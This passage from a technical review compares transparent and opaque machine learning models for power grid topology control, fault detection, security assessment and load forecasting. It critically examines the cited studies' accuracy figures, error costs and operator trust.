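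The choice of training examples may also have helped the tree. It learned only from states with heavily loaded lines, so it did not use any of its 100 end points on calm days. Dmitruka and Freivalds consider all of these explanations plausible but did not test them separately. An easy check would be to have the network always take its most probable action. If it then survived about as long as the tree, most of the tree's advantage would come from removing the randomness.

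Another possibility is that the task needs very few decisions. Two of the 219 actions, which rearrange substations 8 and 3, dominated the network's choices. The tree's first split tests which busbar a particular piece of equipment is connected to, which may amount to checking whether the controller has already made a certain switch. The tree and the forest also survived almost the same number of steps in total, 472,802 and 472,804. Perhaps one or two early switches put the grid into a sturdier arrangement and later decisions hardly matter. If so, a two-line rule might do as well as the tree, but the study did not include one.

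The tree has 18 levels, so explaining one action can mean following up to 18 conditions. An engineer could audit it over a few days, but a control-room operator could not check it every five minutes. The random forest has 190,628 nodes and performed no better than the single tree.

A controller can also survive an episode despite dangerous overloads. In one episode it completed, the tree briefly drove a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, but on a real grid this could disconnect a line just when others are heavily loaded. In another episode, all the controllers failed at about the same time, including the one that did nothing. The simulated grid is also tiny. A national grid has far more substations and possible switches, and a tree that could handle them might be too large to read.

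### Why a poor copy can control well

The random forest agreed with the network in only 63.3% of test states, compared with 78.3% for the decision tree, yet both kept the grid running equally long. The full EBM explained only 61% of the variation in the wind farm policy's actions but kept 95% of the policy's saving. Even LightGBM, an opaque model, explained only 72% of the variation.

One reason is that many disagreements are harmless. Suppose the network gives one switching action a probability of 41% and another 39%, and both would relieve the overloaded line. If the tree picks the second, that counts as a mistake, although the grid is just as safe. The tree's action was among the network's three most probable actions in 99.9% of test states, which suggests that most disagreements were of this kind. It doesn't prove it, because a network that mostly uses two actions will often have both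 in its top three.

At the wind farm, a wrong action also costs little when the imbalance price is close to zero. Where the teacher is wrong, copying it more closely makes the result worse. In the grid study, a copy that matched the network perfectly would have completed about 37 episodes instead of 59.

### Trials that would settle the matter

The Brussels experiment is a good template for trials in homes, but it needs real occupants, at least a full year and fairer comparisons. The neural network should finish training in simulation before the trial begins. The trees should be trained on a full year of data, so that they do not apply rules learned from winter data in spring, and each tree's maximum size should be fixed in advance. The comparison should also include a hand-written rule that takes prices into account. Besides the bill, the researchers should record how long and how far rooms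 fall below the temperature the occupant asked for, and how many hours engineers spend on each controller.

Rotating controllers is harder with heat pumps. The Brussels team fully charged every battery before each switch so that no controller inherited an advantage, but nobody can reset the heat stored in a building's walls that way. Each controller would have to run for perhaps a week or two at a time, with the first days left out of the comparison.

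Simulated bills with perfect foresight ranged from €137.90 to €139.50 across the four schedules, which suggests the Brussels rotation was fair to within about 1%. But a programming error on one day added €4.80 to the bill for model predictive control, nearly 3% of the total. A 48-day trial therefore cannot reliably detect a 5% loss from using a tree.

A wind farm is easier to test because each 15-minute period is settled separately. An operator could randomly assign a controller to each period and collect 96 comparisons a day. But costs vary so much that a year of alternating between the neural policy and the full EBM would leave a margin of error of about €0.20 per MW per period, more than the €0.15 gap in the simulation. The operator could reduce this margin by estimating what each period would have cost without control and comparing only the savings. The €0.27 cost of pruning would be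 easier to detect, and the company needs that figure most if it intends to deploy only a model its experts can defend.

Experimental switching on a real transmission grid would be too risky, so that test has to start on a larger simulated grid. The test should include a fully trained network, several training runs, sudden line failures and the two-line rule. The best tree could then recommend actions in a real control room without carrying them out, while engineers simulate what each action would have done to the grid.

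## Fault detection and security assessment

A relay must respond to a short circuit within milliseconds, so engineers can't check its decision first, as they can with a recommended switching action. They can inspect its model only before installation or after a failure. Security assessment gives them minutes to check a result, and its results affect which power stations run. In both tasks, one kind of mistake, either a missed problem or a false alarm, can do far more harm than the other, and accuracy scores don't reflect this.

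### Detecting faults from raw measurements

*A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Fault Detection*, by a group in Erlangen, compares 14 classifiers on a simulated grid with four transmission lines. A relay at each end of every line measures current and voltage on three phases, which gives 48 measurements every 50 microseconds. The classifiers had to use 10 to 50 milliseconds of these measurements to detect whether a three-phase short circuit began in that window and, if so, on which line. The German electricity industry requires relays on the highest-voltage lines to detect such a fault within 25 milliseconds, so the shorter windows matter most.

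| F1 score | Detecting the fault | Finding the line |
|---|---|---|
| Three linear models | below 0.69 | 0.58 or less |
| Single decision tree | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Best models | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With 10-millisecond windows, each of the ten test rounds had only 50 windows in which a fault began. The decision tree's F1 of 0.96 therefore means about four errors per round, compared with one for the best models, which include a neural network, boosted trees and a random forest. The tree took 0.09 milliseconds per window and the neural network 0.34, a difference too small to be a reason to prefer the tree.

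The linear models fail because alternating current changes sign. Suppose the current on a line normally peaks at 1 kA and rises to 5 kA during a fault. At any one sample, the fault current could be +5 kA or −5 kA, depending on the wave's position when the fault began. A linear model that gives this sample a positive weight raises its fault score in the first case and lowers it in the second. This problem affects nearly all of the 9,600 inputs in a 10-millisecond window (200 samples of 48 measurements). Finding the faulted line is even harder because the models had only 450 training examples for 9,600 weights at this window length.

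A decision tree can handle the changing sign with two tests, whether the sample is above 2 kA and whether it is below −2 kA. But each test applies to a value such as the phase B current at the fifth relay, 3.15 milliseconds into the window, and an engineer has no expectation for that value to compare with the tree's threshold. The reading 50 microseconds later is almost identical, so which one the tree uses is close to arbitrary, and slightly different training data could produce a completely different set of tests. The tree is transparent by definition, but reading it would tell a protection engineer very little.

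The test is also easier than a relay's job in one respect. The windows move in steps of 5 milliseconds and line up with the start of the fault, so the fault starts exactly in the middle of every 10-millisecond window labelled as a fault, while real faults can start at any point. Windows that lie entirely inside a fault are labelled fault-free, so a model has to detect the start of a fault, not just a large current. The simulations cover only three-phase faults, which make up about 5% of real faults.

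### What physically meaningful inputs change

Engineers can remove the changing sign before giving the data to a model by computing the root mean square of the current, which is the square root of the average of the squared samples. In the example, it is 0.7 kA over any half cycle of the normal wave and 3.5 kA over any half cycle during the fault, so one threshold separates the two, and 48 such values can replace the 9,600 samples. A threshold on current works less well where solar panels and batteries supply much of the power, because their electronics limit the fault current.

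Phung, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks*, tested how much the choice of inputs affects fault diagnosis. They simulated about 9,000 faults on each of three standard test networks, with 13, 34 and 123 nodes. The task was to identify whether a fault connected one line to ground, two lines to each other or all three lines, using voltages from one instant before the fault and one during it. Because this diagnosis comes after a fault has occurred, it would help repair crews more than relays.

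On the 13-node network, logistic regression identified 66.6% of faults correctly when its inputs described the voltages on phases A, B and C separately. This rose to 87.0% when the inputs were instead the voltage drops at the most disturbed point, sorted from deepest to shallowest, and measures of the imbalance between phases. XGBoost scored 90.6% with the first set of inputs and 90.8% with the second, so changing the inputs narrowed the gap between the two models from 24 percentage points to about 4.

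A fault on one line might lower that phase's voltage by 40% and leave the others unchanged, while a three-phase fault lowers all three by 40%. With separate phases, the one-line fault may appear in any of three inputs, and a linear model cannot express the rule "only one of these is large". Sorting the drops from largest to smallest turns every one-line fault into 40, 0, 0 and every three-phase fault into 40, 40, 40, so a linear model can separate them with a positive weight on the third value. The trees in XGBoost can learn the rule from unsorted phases, which is why sorting made almost no difference to it.

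Phung and colleagues also compared 13 classifiers using the full set of voltage measurements from three sensors. The table shows the percentage of faults each model identified correctly with standard and with more precise sensors. The nearest-neighbours method compares a new fault with the most similar training examples, and the nearest-template method compares it with simulated faults that contain no measurement error.

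| | 13 nodes, standard | 13 nodes, precise | 34 nodes, standard | 34 nodes, precise | 123 nodes, standard | 123 nodes, precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.8 | 85.9 | 96.1 | 96.8 | 52.1 | 58.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.1 | 94.3 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 68.0 | 88.0 |
| Nearest template | 86.0 | 89.1 | 94.6 | 96.1 | 75.5 | 84.1 |
| Best tree ensemble | 91.4 | 97.7 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 86.4 | 95.4 |

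On the 34-node network, whose long lines produce large voltage changes, logistic regression with standard sensors is within a point of the best ensemble, but it is nearly useless on the largest network. The two methods that compare faults with stored examples do much better there, and they are readable in practice because an engineer can look up the examples they matched.

More precise sensors increase the opaque models' relative advantage. With standard sensors, the best readable method on the 123-node network makes 80% more errors than the best ensemble, and with precise sensors it makes 161% more. The gap grows from 63% to 148% on the 13-node network and from 18% to 180% on the 34-node network. Measurement error hides part of the difference between models, as random behaviour does in load forecasting for a small feeder. A company that upgrades its sensors may therefore need to compare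 the models again.

Phung and colleagues did not test a GAM, an EBM or a standalone decision tree, although a pair term in an EBM could represent much of the "only one phase" rule without sorting.

They also tested referring the opaque LightGBM's doubtful cases to a slower method. When LightGBM referred the least certain 13–16% of faults on the 13- and 123-node networks, it identified 99% of the rest correctly. A simpler check that does not use the classifier did nearly as well. It measures how much closer a new fault lies to known faults of one type than to those of any other type. An engineer could follow this check even if the classifier stayed opaque.

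### When every model scores 99%

Basnet and Sen (2026), in *Robust Fault Detection and Classification in Power Systems*, compared six models on simulated faults in a 13-node network. They first reduced each recording to 13 quantities, such as average current, range and an estimate of the current flowing to ground. All six models were more than 99% accurate on data without added noise. The table shows each model's errors per 10,000 cases.

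| | Detecting a fault | Identifying its type |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed neural network | 14 | 21 |
| XGBoost | 28 | 20 |
| Random forest | 28 | 26 |
| Support vector machine | 35 | 19 |
| LSTM | 62 | 25 |
| Neural network | 66 | 26 |

These results show a ceiling effect, in which a test is so easy that every model scores close to the maximum and the remaining differences are too small to rank the models. In identifying the type of fault, the best and worst models differ by 7 cases in 10,000. The ranking also changes between tasks, with the random forest falling from joint second in detection to joint last in identifying fault types. None of the six models is transparent. If Basnet and Sen had added logistic regression and it had also scored 99%, transparency would have seemed not to reduce accuracy, but only because the test was easy.

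In detection, the plain neural network makes nearly five times as many errors as the physics-informed one, a difference that would matter to a utility if it held on real recordings. But Basnet and Sen balanced the fault types by generating artificial examples between existing ones. If they did this before setting aside the test data, some test cases could be close copies of training cases.

The physics-informed network is a neural network trained with an added penalty for violating Ohm's law. The paper describes this as a source of physical interpretability. The penalty may keep the network's answers plausible, but it does not let anyone trace an answer back to the inputs, so the network is still opaque.

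Basnet and Sen trained the models on data with 2–5% added noise, which should make the test harder. The random forest and the support vector machine lost almost no accuracy, and the plain and physics-informed neural networks fluctuated slightly. XGBoost and the LSTM stayed stable in detecting faults but fluctuated more in identifying fault types. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that the physics-informed network does particularly well with noise. Basnet and Sen had first tried noise of up to 20% but capped it at 5% to keep the models stable, which excluded the conditions most likely to reveal differences between the models.

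Easy tests can hide differences between fault detection methods. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) reports accuracies of 99.7% for a random forest and 99.0% for a neural network, with a perfect AUC for both. Phung and colleagues recreated the conditions of an earlier sensor placement study, with no measurement error and only low-resistance faults. Every set of sensors, including sets chosen at random, identified at least 99.9% of the faults. With measurement error, high-resistance faults and only three sensors, the choice of location changed the accuracy on the largest network from 85.9% to 89.8%.

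High-resistance faults, such as a line touching a tree, are hard to identify because they barely change the voltage. With standard sensors on the 13-node network, LightGBM identified 98–100% of faults below 1 ohm but only 66% of those between 32 and 100 ohms. Comparisons of transparent and opaque relays should report high-resistance faults separately, because most faults are easier to identify and overall accuracy will hide poor results on the hard ones.

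### Predicting faults on an Arctic grid

Scores are far lower on real data. In *Detecting and Interpreting Faults in Vulnerable Power Grids with Machine Learning*, Eikeland, Chiesa and colleagues (2021) studied a community in northern Norway whose grid runs close to its capacity. They tried to predict faults one minute ahead from six weather measurements and six measurements of power quality. The data contain 90 faults from ten weeks in 2021 and 1,647 normal moments.

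A neural network scored highest, with a weighted F1 of 0.803, and a ridge classifier, which is a linear model, came second with 0.785. Both caught 14 of the 18 faults in an average test round. The neural network raised 45 false alarms and the linear model 57, out of about 330 normal moments. These counts would give weighted F1 scores of about 0.89 and 0.87 by the paper's formula, which do not match the published scores, but the order is the same. The weighted score depends mostly on the normal moments. For the faults alone, the counts give an F1 of only 0.36 for the neural network and 0.31 for the linear model.

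The false alarms are a bigger problem than the test results suggest, because Eikeland and colleagues kept only one normal minute in every 60. If run every minute, the linear model would raise an alarm in about 17% of normal minutes, or four hours a day, and the neural network in 14%, or a little over three hours. The local power company is installing a large battery that should switch on just before a fault, and neither model is precise enough to control it. The models' scores may also be too high, because some faults happened a minute apart, and a random split can put one in the training data and the other in the test data.

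A more complex model would probably not have caught the remaining faults. In one test round, all the classifiers missed the same five faults. One had an empty measurement, two were faults to ground that the inputs describe poorly, one lasted 200 seconds instead of the usual 25–30, and one had no clear explanation. Better measurements would help more than a better classifier. The linear models' weights also gave the company information it could act on. Wind gusts had a large weight in all three models, and flicker, a rapid variation in voltage, had a large weight in two.

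### How a tree learns a safe operating boundary

For security assessment, the training data come from simulations, because real grids are rarely insecure. In *Sample-Derived Disjunctive Rules for Secure Power System Operation*, Cremer, Konstantelos and colleagues (2018) drew 500,000 random combinations of loads and power station outputs for a test grid with 39 buses. For each one, they calculated whether the grid could survive the loss of any single line without cutting off customers, and labelled the combination acceptable or unacceptable.

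The training algorithm then searches all 65 inputs for the question that best separates the two labels, for example whether the flow on a certain line exceeds 800 MW. It repeats the search within each of the two groups until a group contains almost only one label or the tree reaches its size limit. The final tree had 200 end points, 82 of them acceptable. Each acceptable end point is a list of at most 14 limits that together describe one safe region.

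Ordinary questions about one input are a poor fit for many grid limits. Suppose two lines, A and B, run in parallel, and half of A's flow moves to B if A fails. If B can carry 900 MW, the grid is secure as long as

flow on B + 0.5 × flow on A ≤ 900 MW

With A at 600 MW and B at 500 MW, B would carry 800 MW after the failure, which is safe. With A at 400 MW and B at 750 MW, B would carry 950 MW, which is unsafe. An ordinary tree can only approximate this sloping boundary with a staircase of separate limits on A and B. An oblique split tests a weighted sum of several inputs, so one such split can represent the boundary.

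An oblique split that weights every one of a grid's hundreds of inputs is as hard to read as a large linear model. *Sparse Oblique Decision Tree for Power System Security Rules Extraction and Embedding* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty during training that sets most of the weights to zero. The paper compares these sparse trees with ordinary oblique trees on three test grids with large shares of renewable power.

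With one or two levels, sparse and ordinary oblique trees were about equally accurate. With three to six levels, the sparse trees were about 2 percentage points more accurate, on both the smallest and largest grids. At six levels, the ordinary trees had 29, 43 and 32 end points on the three grids, nearly twice as many as sparse trees with a well-chosen penalty. The ordinary trees were less accurate because they had partly fitted quirks of the 8,000 training simulations. Hou and colleagues did not test an opaque model, so the accuracy lost by using a sparse tree instead of a neural network on these grids is unknown.

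### From rules to dispatch

The program that chooses the cheapest output for each power station is called economic dispatch. It can obey a tree's rules directly, which is a practical advantage that few opaque models offer. The program has to satisfy all the limits of one acceptable end point, and it is free to choose which. Engineers give each end point a variable z that is 1 if the program chooses it and 0 otherwise, and add a large number M to the limits:

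flow on B + 0.5 × flow on A ≤ 900 + M × (1 − z)

If z is 1, the limit is 900 MW. If z is 0 and M is 10,000, the limit is 10,900 MW, which the flows never reach, so it has no effect. A final equation requires the z variables to add up to 1. A small tree is easier to read, and it also makes the problem faster to solve because fewer end points mean fewer variables.

Hou and colleagues ran dispatch on 2,000 new combinations of load and renewable output. The table shows the percentage of results that were secure.

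| | 30 buses | 73 buses | 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security rules | 62.2 | 76.0 | 52.9 |
| Rules from ordinary oblique tree | 95.0 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Rules from sparse oblique tree | 95.9 | 85.1 | 93.5 |

Even the sparse rules left 4–15% of the results insecure, although the trees had been fairly accurate in testing. In a much more extreme case, Cremer and colleagues' tree was wrong on at most 0.02% of test states, but at least 70% of the results were unacceptable when dispatch followed its rules. Test states are scattered over the whole range of conditions, whereas dispatch selects the cheapest state the rules allow, which usually lies at the edge of a safe region, where the tree is most likely to be slightly wrong.

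Tightening every limit by the same margin solved the problem. With a 48 MW margin, all 100 test cases became acceptable, and generation cost about 1% more than with exactly calculated security limits. The extra cost could be higher on a real grid, because the power stations in the simulation had fairly similar costs. An opaque model in the same role would have the same problem, and its errors would be harder to locate.

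### Trees and neural networks in stability assessment

The loss of accuracy is clearer for transient stability, meaning whether generators stay in step with each other after a fault. Transient stability depends on the interaction of many generators, so decision trees that test one input at a time predict it poorly. *Transient-Stability-Aware Frequency Provision in IBR-Rich Grids via Information Gap Decision Theory* (2025) reports an RMSE of 0.416 for a decision tree and 0.073 for a support vector machine on a 39-bus grid, and its deep learning model did better than both.

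Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree*, tried to close the gap on a simplified Chinese regional grid with 15 generators. Like Dmitruka and Freivalds in topology control, they fit a tree to a neural network's outputs. They also add inputs from power engineering, such as the sine of each generator's angle. Their main change is to penalise the network during training for the average number of tests a tree needs to reproduce its outputs. A stronger penalty pushes the network towards simpler behaviour and so favours a smaller tree.

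| Penalty on tree depth | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Agreement between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with ordinary tree | 97.3% | 75.0% | 76.1% |
| 0.01 | 97.1% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 88.2% | 91.3% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 92.6% | 97.1% |
| 10 | 86.9% | 84.6% | 97.4% |
| 100 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 99.1% |

As the penalty rises to 1, the trees become simpler and more accurate because the network is easier to copy. Beyond that, the network itself becomes too simple. In the last row, the tree copies the network almost perfectly, but both are wrong more than half the time. At a penalty of 0.01, the engineering inputs raised the tree's accuracy by only about 1.5 points.

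The best tree has an error rate of 7.4%, nearly three times the unrestricted network's 2.7%. Wang and colleagues intend the network to make the prediction and the tree to explain it. At a penalty of 1, the network's error rate would be 5.7%, about twice the unrestricted rate, and the tree would still contradict the network in 2.9% of cases. Using the tree to make the predictions as well would add only 1.7 percentage points of error and remove the contradictions. Wang and colleagues did not fit a tree directly to the simulated outcomes, so a better tree may exist.

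### Missed alarms and false alarms

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but in security assessment some errors are much worse than others. *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) reports an opaque model that predicts instability with 92.9% accuracy on one grid and 91.5% on another. Despite the similar accuracies, it misses 2.5% of unstable events on the first grid and 10.5% on the second, about four times the rate.

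The imbalance between false alarms and missed insecure states often comes from the training data. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (Cremer and Strbac, 2019) trained a three-level decision tree on a six-bus grid where 89% of the states were secure. The tree was wrong only 0.9% of the time. It raised a false alarm in 0.3% of the secure states but missed 5.4% of the insecure ones, because errors on the smaller group hardly affect the total error.

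The next table applies these error rates to 10,000 states, of which 1,100 are insecure, and compares the tree with a hypothetical, more cautious one. A false alarm costs €5,000 in unnecessary changes to power station output. A missed insecure state leads to a blackout only if the failure occurs, so with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure and a blackout costing €100 million, the expected cost of each missed state is €100,000.

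| | Cremer and Strbac's tree | Cautious tree |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 27 | 178 |
| Missed insecure states | 59 | 11 |
| Accuracy | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| F1 score | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Expected cost | €6.0 million | €2.0 million |

The cautious tree makes more than twice as many errors, but together they cost a third as much. It raises 151 more false alarms and misses 48 fewer insecure states, so it is the better choice whenever a miss costs more than about three times as much as a false alarm. In their tests on the French grid, Cremer and Strbac assume that a miss costs 500 to 10,000 times as much. Even when an opaque model is more accurate than a transparent one, an operator therefore has to check which errors it avoids.

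An operator can also make a model more cautious without retraining it, by lowering the probability at which it raises an alarm. If the model gives a probability p that a state is insecure, the expected cost of ignoring the state is p × €100,000 and the expected cost of an unnecessary alarm is (1 − p) × €5,000. The alarm is cheaper whenever p is above 4.8%, so the usual threshold of 50% is far too high. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. Cremer and Strbac found that the raw scores of their boosted trees were not accurate probabilities, and that shifting the threshold on these scores increased the risk when the costs were very unequal. After they fitted the scores to observed frequencies, shifting the threshold reduced the risk.

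They then used the model to decide which states to simulate in full. On the French grid, 11 models (one for each possible failure) misclassified 1,093 of 16,500 combinations of operating state and failure. When the riskiest cases were simulated first, the remaining risk halved after 1,167 simulations, or 7% of the total. A full simulation of one French case takes about 57 seconds on a computing cluster, so those simulations take roughly 18 hours, compared with 261 hours for all 16,500.

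An engineer could plot each model in this test as a set of curves, as with an EBM, even though it combines 100 boosted decision trees and looks opaque. This is possible because each tree splits only once, on one input. Cremer and Strbac do not plot these curves, but doing so would be an easy way to find out whether a model that already determines how simulations are allocated also makes sense to the people who run the grid.

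## When operators and regulators accept a transparent model

Control-room staff correct load forecasts for influences the model leaves out, such as a storm that has cut off part of a city, and for the model's recurring errors, such as forecasting too high on Monday mornings. Triebe and colleagues, two of whom work for MISO, want staff to have a simple, traceable model that also gives its uncertainty, so they reject most neural networks regardless of their accuracy.

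### A model built for the control room

Their GAM supplies the uncertainty measure through quantile regression, which trains the model to output a range as well as a single forecast. For a chosen quantile q, the training loss for an actual load y and an output ŷ is

loss = q × (y − ŷ) if y is above ŷ, and (1 − q) × (ŷ − y) if y is below ŷ

With q = 0.99, an output 100 MW too low gets a penalty of 99, and one 100 MW too high gets a penalty of 1. Training therefore pushes the output up to a level that the load should exceed only 1% of the time. A second output with q = 0.01 gives the lower end of a 98% range. The range can widen in a heatwave and narrow on a mild weekday, so staff can see when a correction is most likely to be worth making.

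Triebe and colleagues tested the model on MISO's 37 utility areas over the first nine months of 2021. The naive forecast repeats the load from 48 hours earlier. The last column shows each model's error divided by the naive forecast's error in the same area, averaged over the areas.

| Model | MAE (MW) | Error as % of load | Error relative to naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 189.8 | 9.5 | 1.00 |
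| ARIMA (a linear time-series model) | 155.5 | 7.4 | 0.77 |
| Nearest neighbours | 114.3 | 5.8 | 0.61 |
| XGBoost | 108.6 | 5.5 | 0.59 |
| GAM | 78.2 | 4.2 | 0.58 |

The GAM's MAE is 28% lower than XGBoost's, but the two models are almost equal in the last column. That column gives the most weight to areas where the naive forecast already works well, so the GAM probably gained most where load is hard to predict and little elsewhere. XGBoost had the same inputs and comparable settings, but those settings may not have been the best ones for it. The result is good evidence that a GAM can be accurate enough for MISO, and weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned opaque model.

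The same model can forecast individual nodes of the grid. In one utility area with more than 100 nodes, Triebe and colleagues first split the area's forecast among the nodes by their historical shares. The error averaged 7.79 MW per node and was about twice the naive forecast's on a relative measure. Forecasting each node directly cut the average error to 0.38 MW and was 14% better than the naive forecast on the same relative measure.

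Node forecasts would help after a hurricane. Suppose the forecast for an area is 1,200 MW and the storm has disconnected three nodes with forecasts of 30, 18 and 12 MW. Staff can set those three to zero and lower the total to 1,140 MW, instead of guessing what share of the load was lost. They can also see which nodes cause the largest errors. Both benefits come from forecasting each node, so an opaque network that did this would provide them too.

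Another of their examples does depend on transparency. When people stop commuting in a lockdown, the weekly pattern of demand changes, while the effect of temperature should stay about the same. Staff can correct the GAM's weekly term without changing its temperature term, whereas with an opaque model they could only adjust the total forecast.

Because this GAM is strictly additive, it cannot represent the difference if heat raises demand more on working days than at weekends. Triebe and colleagues argue that adding such interactions would make the model too hard for operators to interpret. That seems too strict, since a single heatmap of temperature and day type would probably be readable, but only control-room staff can confirm this. The study did not test whether staff correct forecasts better with the GAM than with a rival model, so it shows only that the model meets a list of needs.

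### Experts who edit the curves

Experts can also change the model itself. *Interactive Generalized Additive Model and Its Applications in Electric Load Forecasting* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) describes a GAM that power engineers can edit through a web page. The team works for Alibaba, which has deployed the tool in several Chinese provinces.

Their GAM draws each curve from straight segments. If a city's load rose by 10 MW between 38 °C and 39 °C, the curve adds about another 10 MW at 40 °C, even if the training data contain no day that hot. An EBM's curve is made of flat steps, so it stays level beyond the last one.

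Engineers can edit the model by giving chosen days more weight in training, or by requiring a curve to rise, fall, bend upwards or bend downwards over a range. To enforce a rising curve, the program moves the curve towards the average of two corrected versions. The first is the lowest rising curve that never goes below the original, and the second is the highest rising curve that never goes above it. If the curve's values at four temperatures are 10, 14, 12 and 16 MW, the first version is 10, 14, 14, 16, the second is 10, 12, 12, 16, and their average is 10, 13, 13, 16. The program repeats this in every training round, so the curves for the other inputs can adjust.

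Yang and colleagues tested the tool on Henan province for 14 July 2022, when the average ground temperature passed 40 °C. The table gives the error for that day as a percentage of load, with large misses weighted more heavily.

| Model | Error on 14 July 2022 |
|---|---|
| EBM | 7.4% |
| Yang and colleagues' GAM, unedited | 7.2% |
| After giving similar hot days more weight | 5.2% |
| After also requiring load to rise from 0 to 25 °C | 4.8% |

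On one hot day, the two edits together cut the error by about a third, to 65% of the EBM's. Yang and colleagues report about 54%, but they compare the final error on that day with the EBM's error over the whole test period.

More than 80% of the improvement came from giving hot days extra weight, which is also possible in opaque models such as XGBoost and neural networks. Transparency mattered for the second edit. The extra weight had distorted the cool end of the temperature curve, and the engineers could see this on the plot and correct it.

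This evidence is promising but thin, because it covers one day in one province and the team chose the edits after that day had passed. Yang and colleagues also do not report how the edited model performed on ordinary days, when the extra weight on heatwaves could have made it worse. A fair test would have engineers edit the model each spring and score it over the following summer.

### Whether people trust and use transparent forecasts

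*Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) argues for transparency because the managers of large buildings are legally responsible for safety and comfort, and will switch off a system they do not trust, however well it did in tests. It calls for interpretable models or meaningful after-the-fact explanations, along with a manual override. Experiments suggest that the override matters more than the transparency.

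Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, recruited 300 people online to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time, and analysed the results of the 280 who passed their attention checks. The task resembles a simple load forecast, though it has nothing to do with energy. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accurate predictions. The researchers told them that a GAM trained on real data was off by 80 bikes on average, and showed about half of them its curves. Some participants had to accept or reject the model's predictions, some could change each one by up to 50 bikes, and some could change them freely.

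Among people who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who saw its curves used it, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Letting people adjust the predictions raised the share who used the model much more, from 51.1% to 73.9%.

The next table shows the average error of the participants' final predictions, in bikes.

| | Saw the curves | Did not see them |
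|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the model | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Adjust by up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Adjust freely | 96.6 | 102.7 |

People who saw the curves did better in every row, by about 6% overall. The difference was not statistically significant, and Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect this small. Every group also did worse than the model alone, which had an average error of about 80 bikes, so most adjustments probably made the predictions less accurate.

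A control room differs from this experiment in ways that should favour transparency. Operators are trained, use the same model every day and often know something the model leaves out. The bike participants saw general plots once, before they began, and never saw a breakdown of an individual prediction. But operators may also be more confident in adjustments that make the forecast worse.

Transparency can also make people trust a model too much. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists who marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings rated their trust in a transparent AI at 8.8, compared with 8.4 for their own manual scoring and 7.3 for an opaque AI. The paper interprets the ratings and comments as a strong sign of misplaced trust. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), players of a loan-approval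 game accepted even a deliberately less accurate system more readily if they could interpret or challenge it. Control room operators could similarly leave a bad forecast uncorrected because the model's breakdown of it looks sensible. However, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and task performance.

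Trials with real grid operators are very scarce, and neither Triebe and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran one. The nearest comparison is *Trustworthy AI* (2025), which is based on observations of and interviews with working and trainee air traffic controllers in Britain. It concludes that controllers will need training in the strengths and weaknesses of any new tool, along with explanations tied to the situations in which they encounter it. This suggests that showing grid staff a plot of the temperature curve once would achieve little.

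A grid trial could run in one control room, because staff there correct a forecast every day. A transmission system operator could randomly assign each day to either a generalized additive model with a breakdown of its forecast or an opaque model with SHAP values, then compare the accuracy of the corrected forecasts over a year. It should also record the uncorrected forecasts, to check whether the staff's corrections improved them.

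### Whether explanations stay the same

Staff can learn how a model behaves only if its explanations do not change without good reason. *Validating Explainer Methods* (Haag, Hopf and Staake, 2026) tested this stability on data from 1,262 Irish households. The task was to estimate a home's yearly electricity use per square metre from 14 characteristics, such as floor area and number of adults. This is not a forecast of future load, but companies use such estimates to tell customers why they consume more than similar homes.

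XGBoost had an RMSE of 9.30, the EBM 10.07 and a linear model 11.04, so using the transparent EBM instead of XGBoost raised the error by about 8%. Haag and colleagues deliberately left out the EBM's pair terms, though including them might have narrowed the gap. They then scored four ways of explaining the estimates: SHAP and LIME for XGBoost, and the built-in explanations of the EBM and the linear model.

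| | SHAP | EBM | LIME | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 100% | 93% | 86% | 14% |
| Stability | 0.697 | 0.716 | 0.634 | 0.660 |
| Overall score | 0.930 | 0.749 | 0.418 | 0.220 |

Consistency is the share of inputs whose effects varied by a similar amount within each of five comparable groups of households. Stability, which has a maximum of 1, measures the extent to which the same inputs rank as most important across clusters of similar homes. The overall score also includes accuracy and faithfulness. Faithfulness is meant to measure whether the inputs named as important really are.

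The faithfulness measure is unfair to transparent models. Haag and colleagues replace the most important input with its average, record how much the estimate changes, and count a large change as a sign of a faithful explanation. But the EBM's explanation is the model's actual calculation, so it is exact by definition, and a small change only means that no single input dominates the estimate. The EBM's second place is therefore no reason to think that its explanations are less faithful than SHAP's explanations of XGBoost.

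Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, tested how much transparent models change when their training data changes. On each of ten public datasets, they trained decision trees, rule lists and linear models 50 times per setup, using slightly different samples. Linear models were the most consistent in which inputs they used, and decision trees were the least.

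This seems to contradict the Irish result, where the linear model did worst on consistency, but the two studies measured different things. Guidotti and Ruggieri checked which inputs a model used, and that list hardly changes for many linear models because they give nearly every input some weight. Haag and colleagues looked at the size of the effects, which can vary a lot even if the list stays the same.

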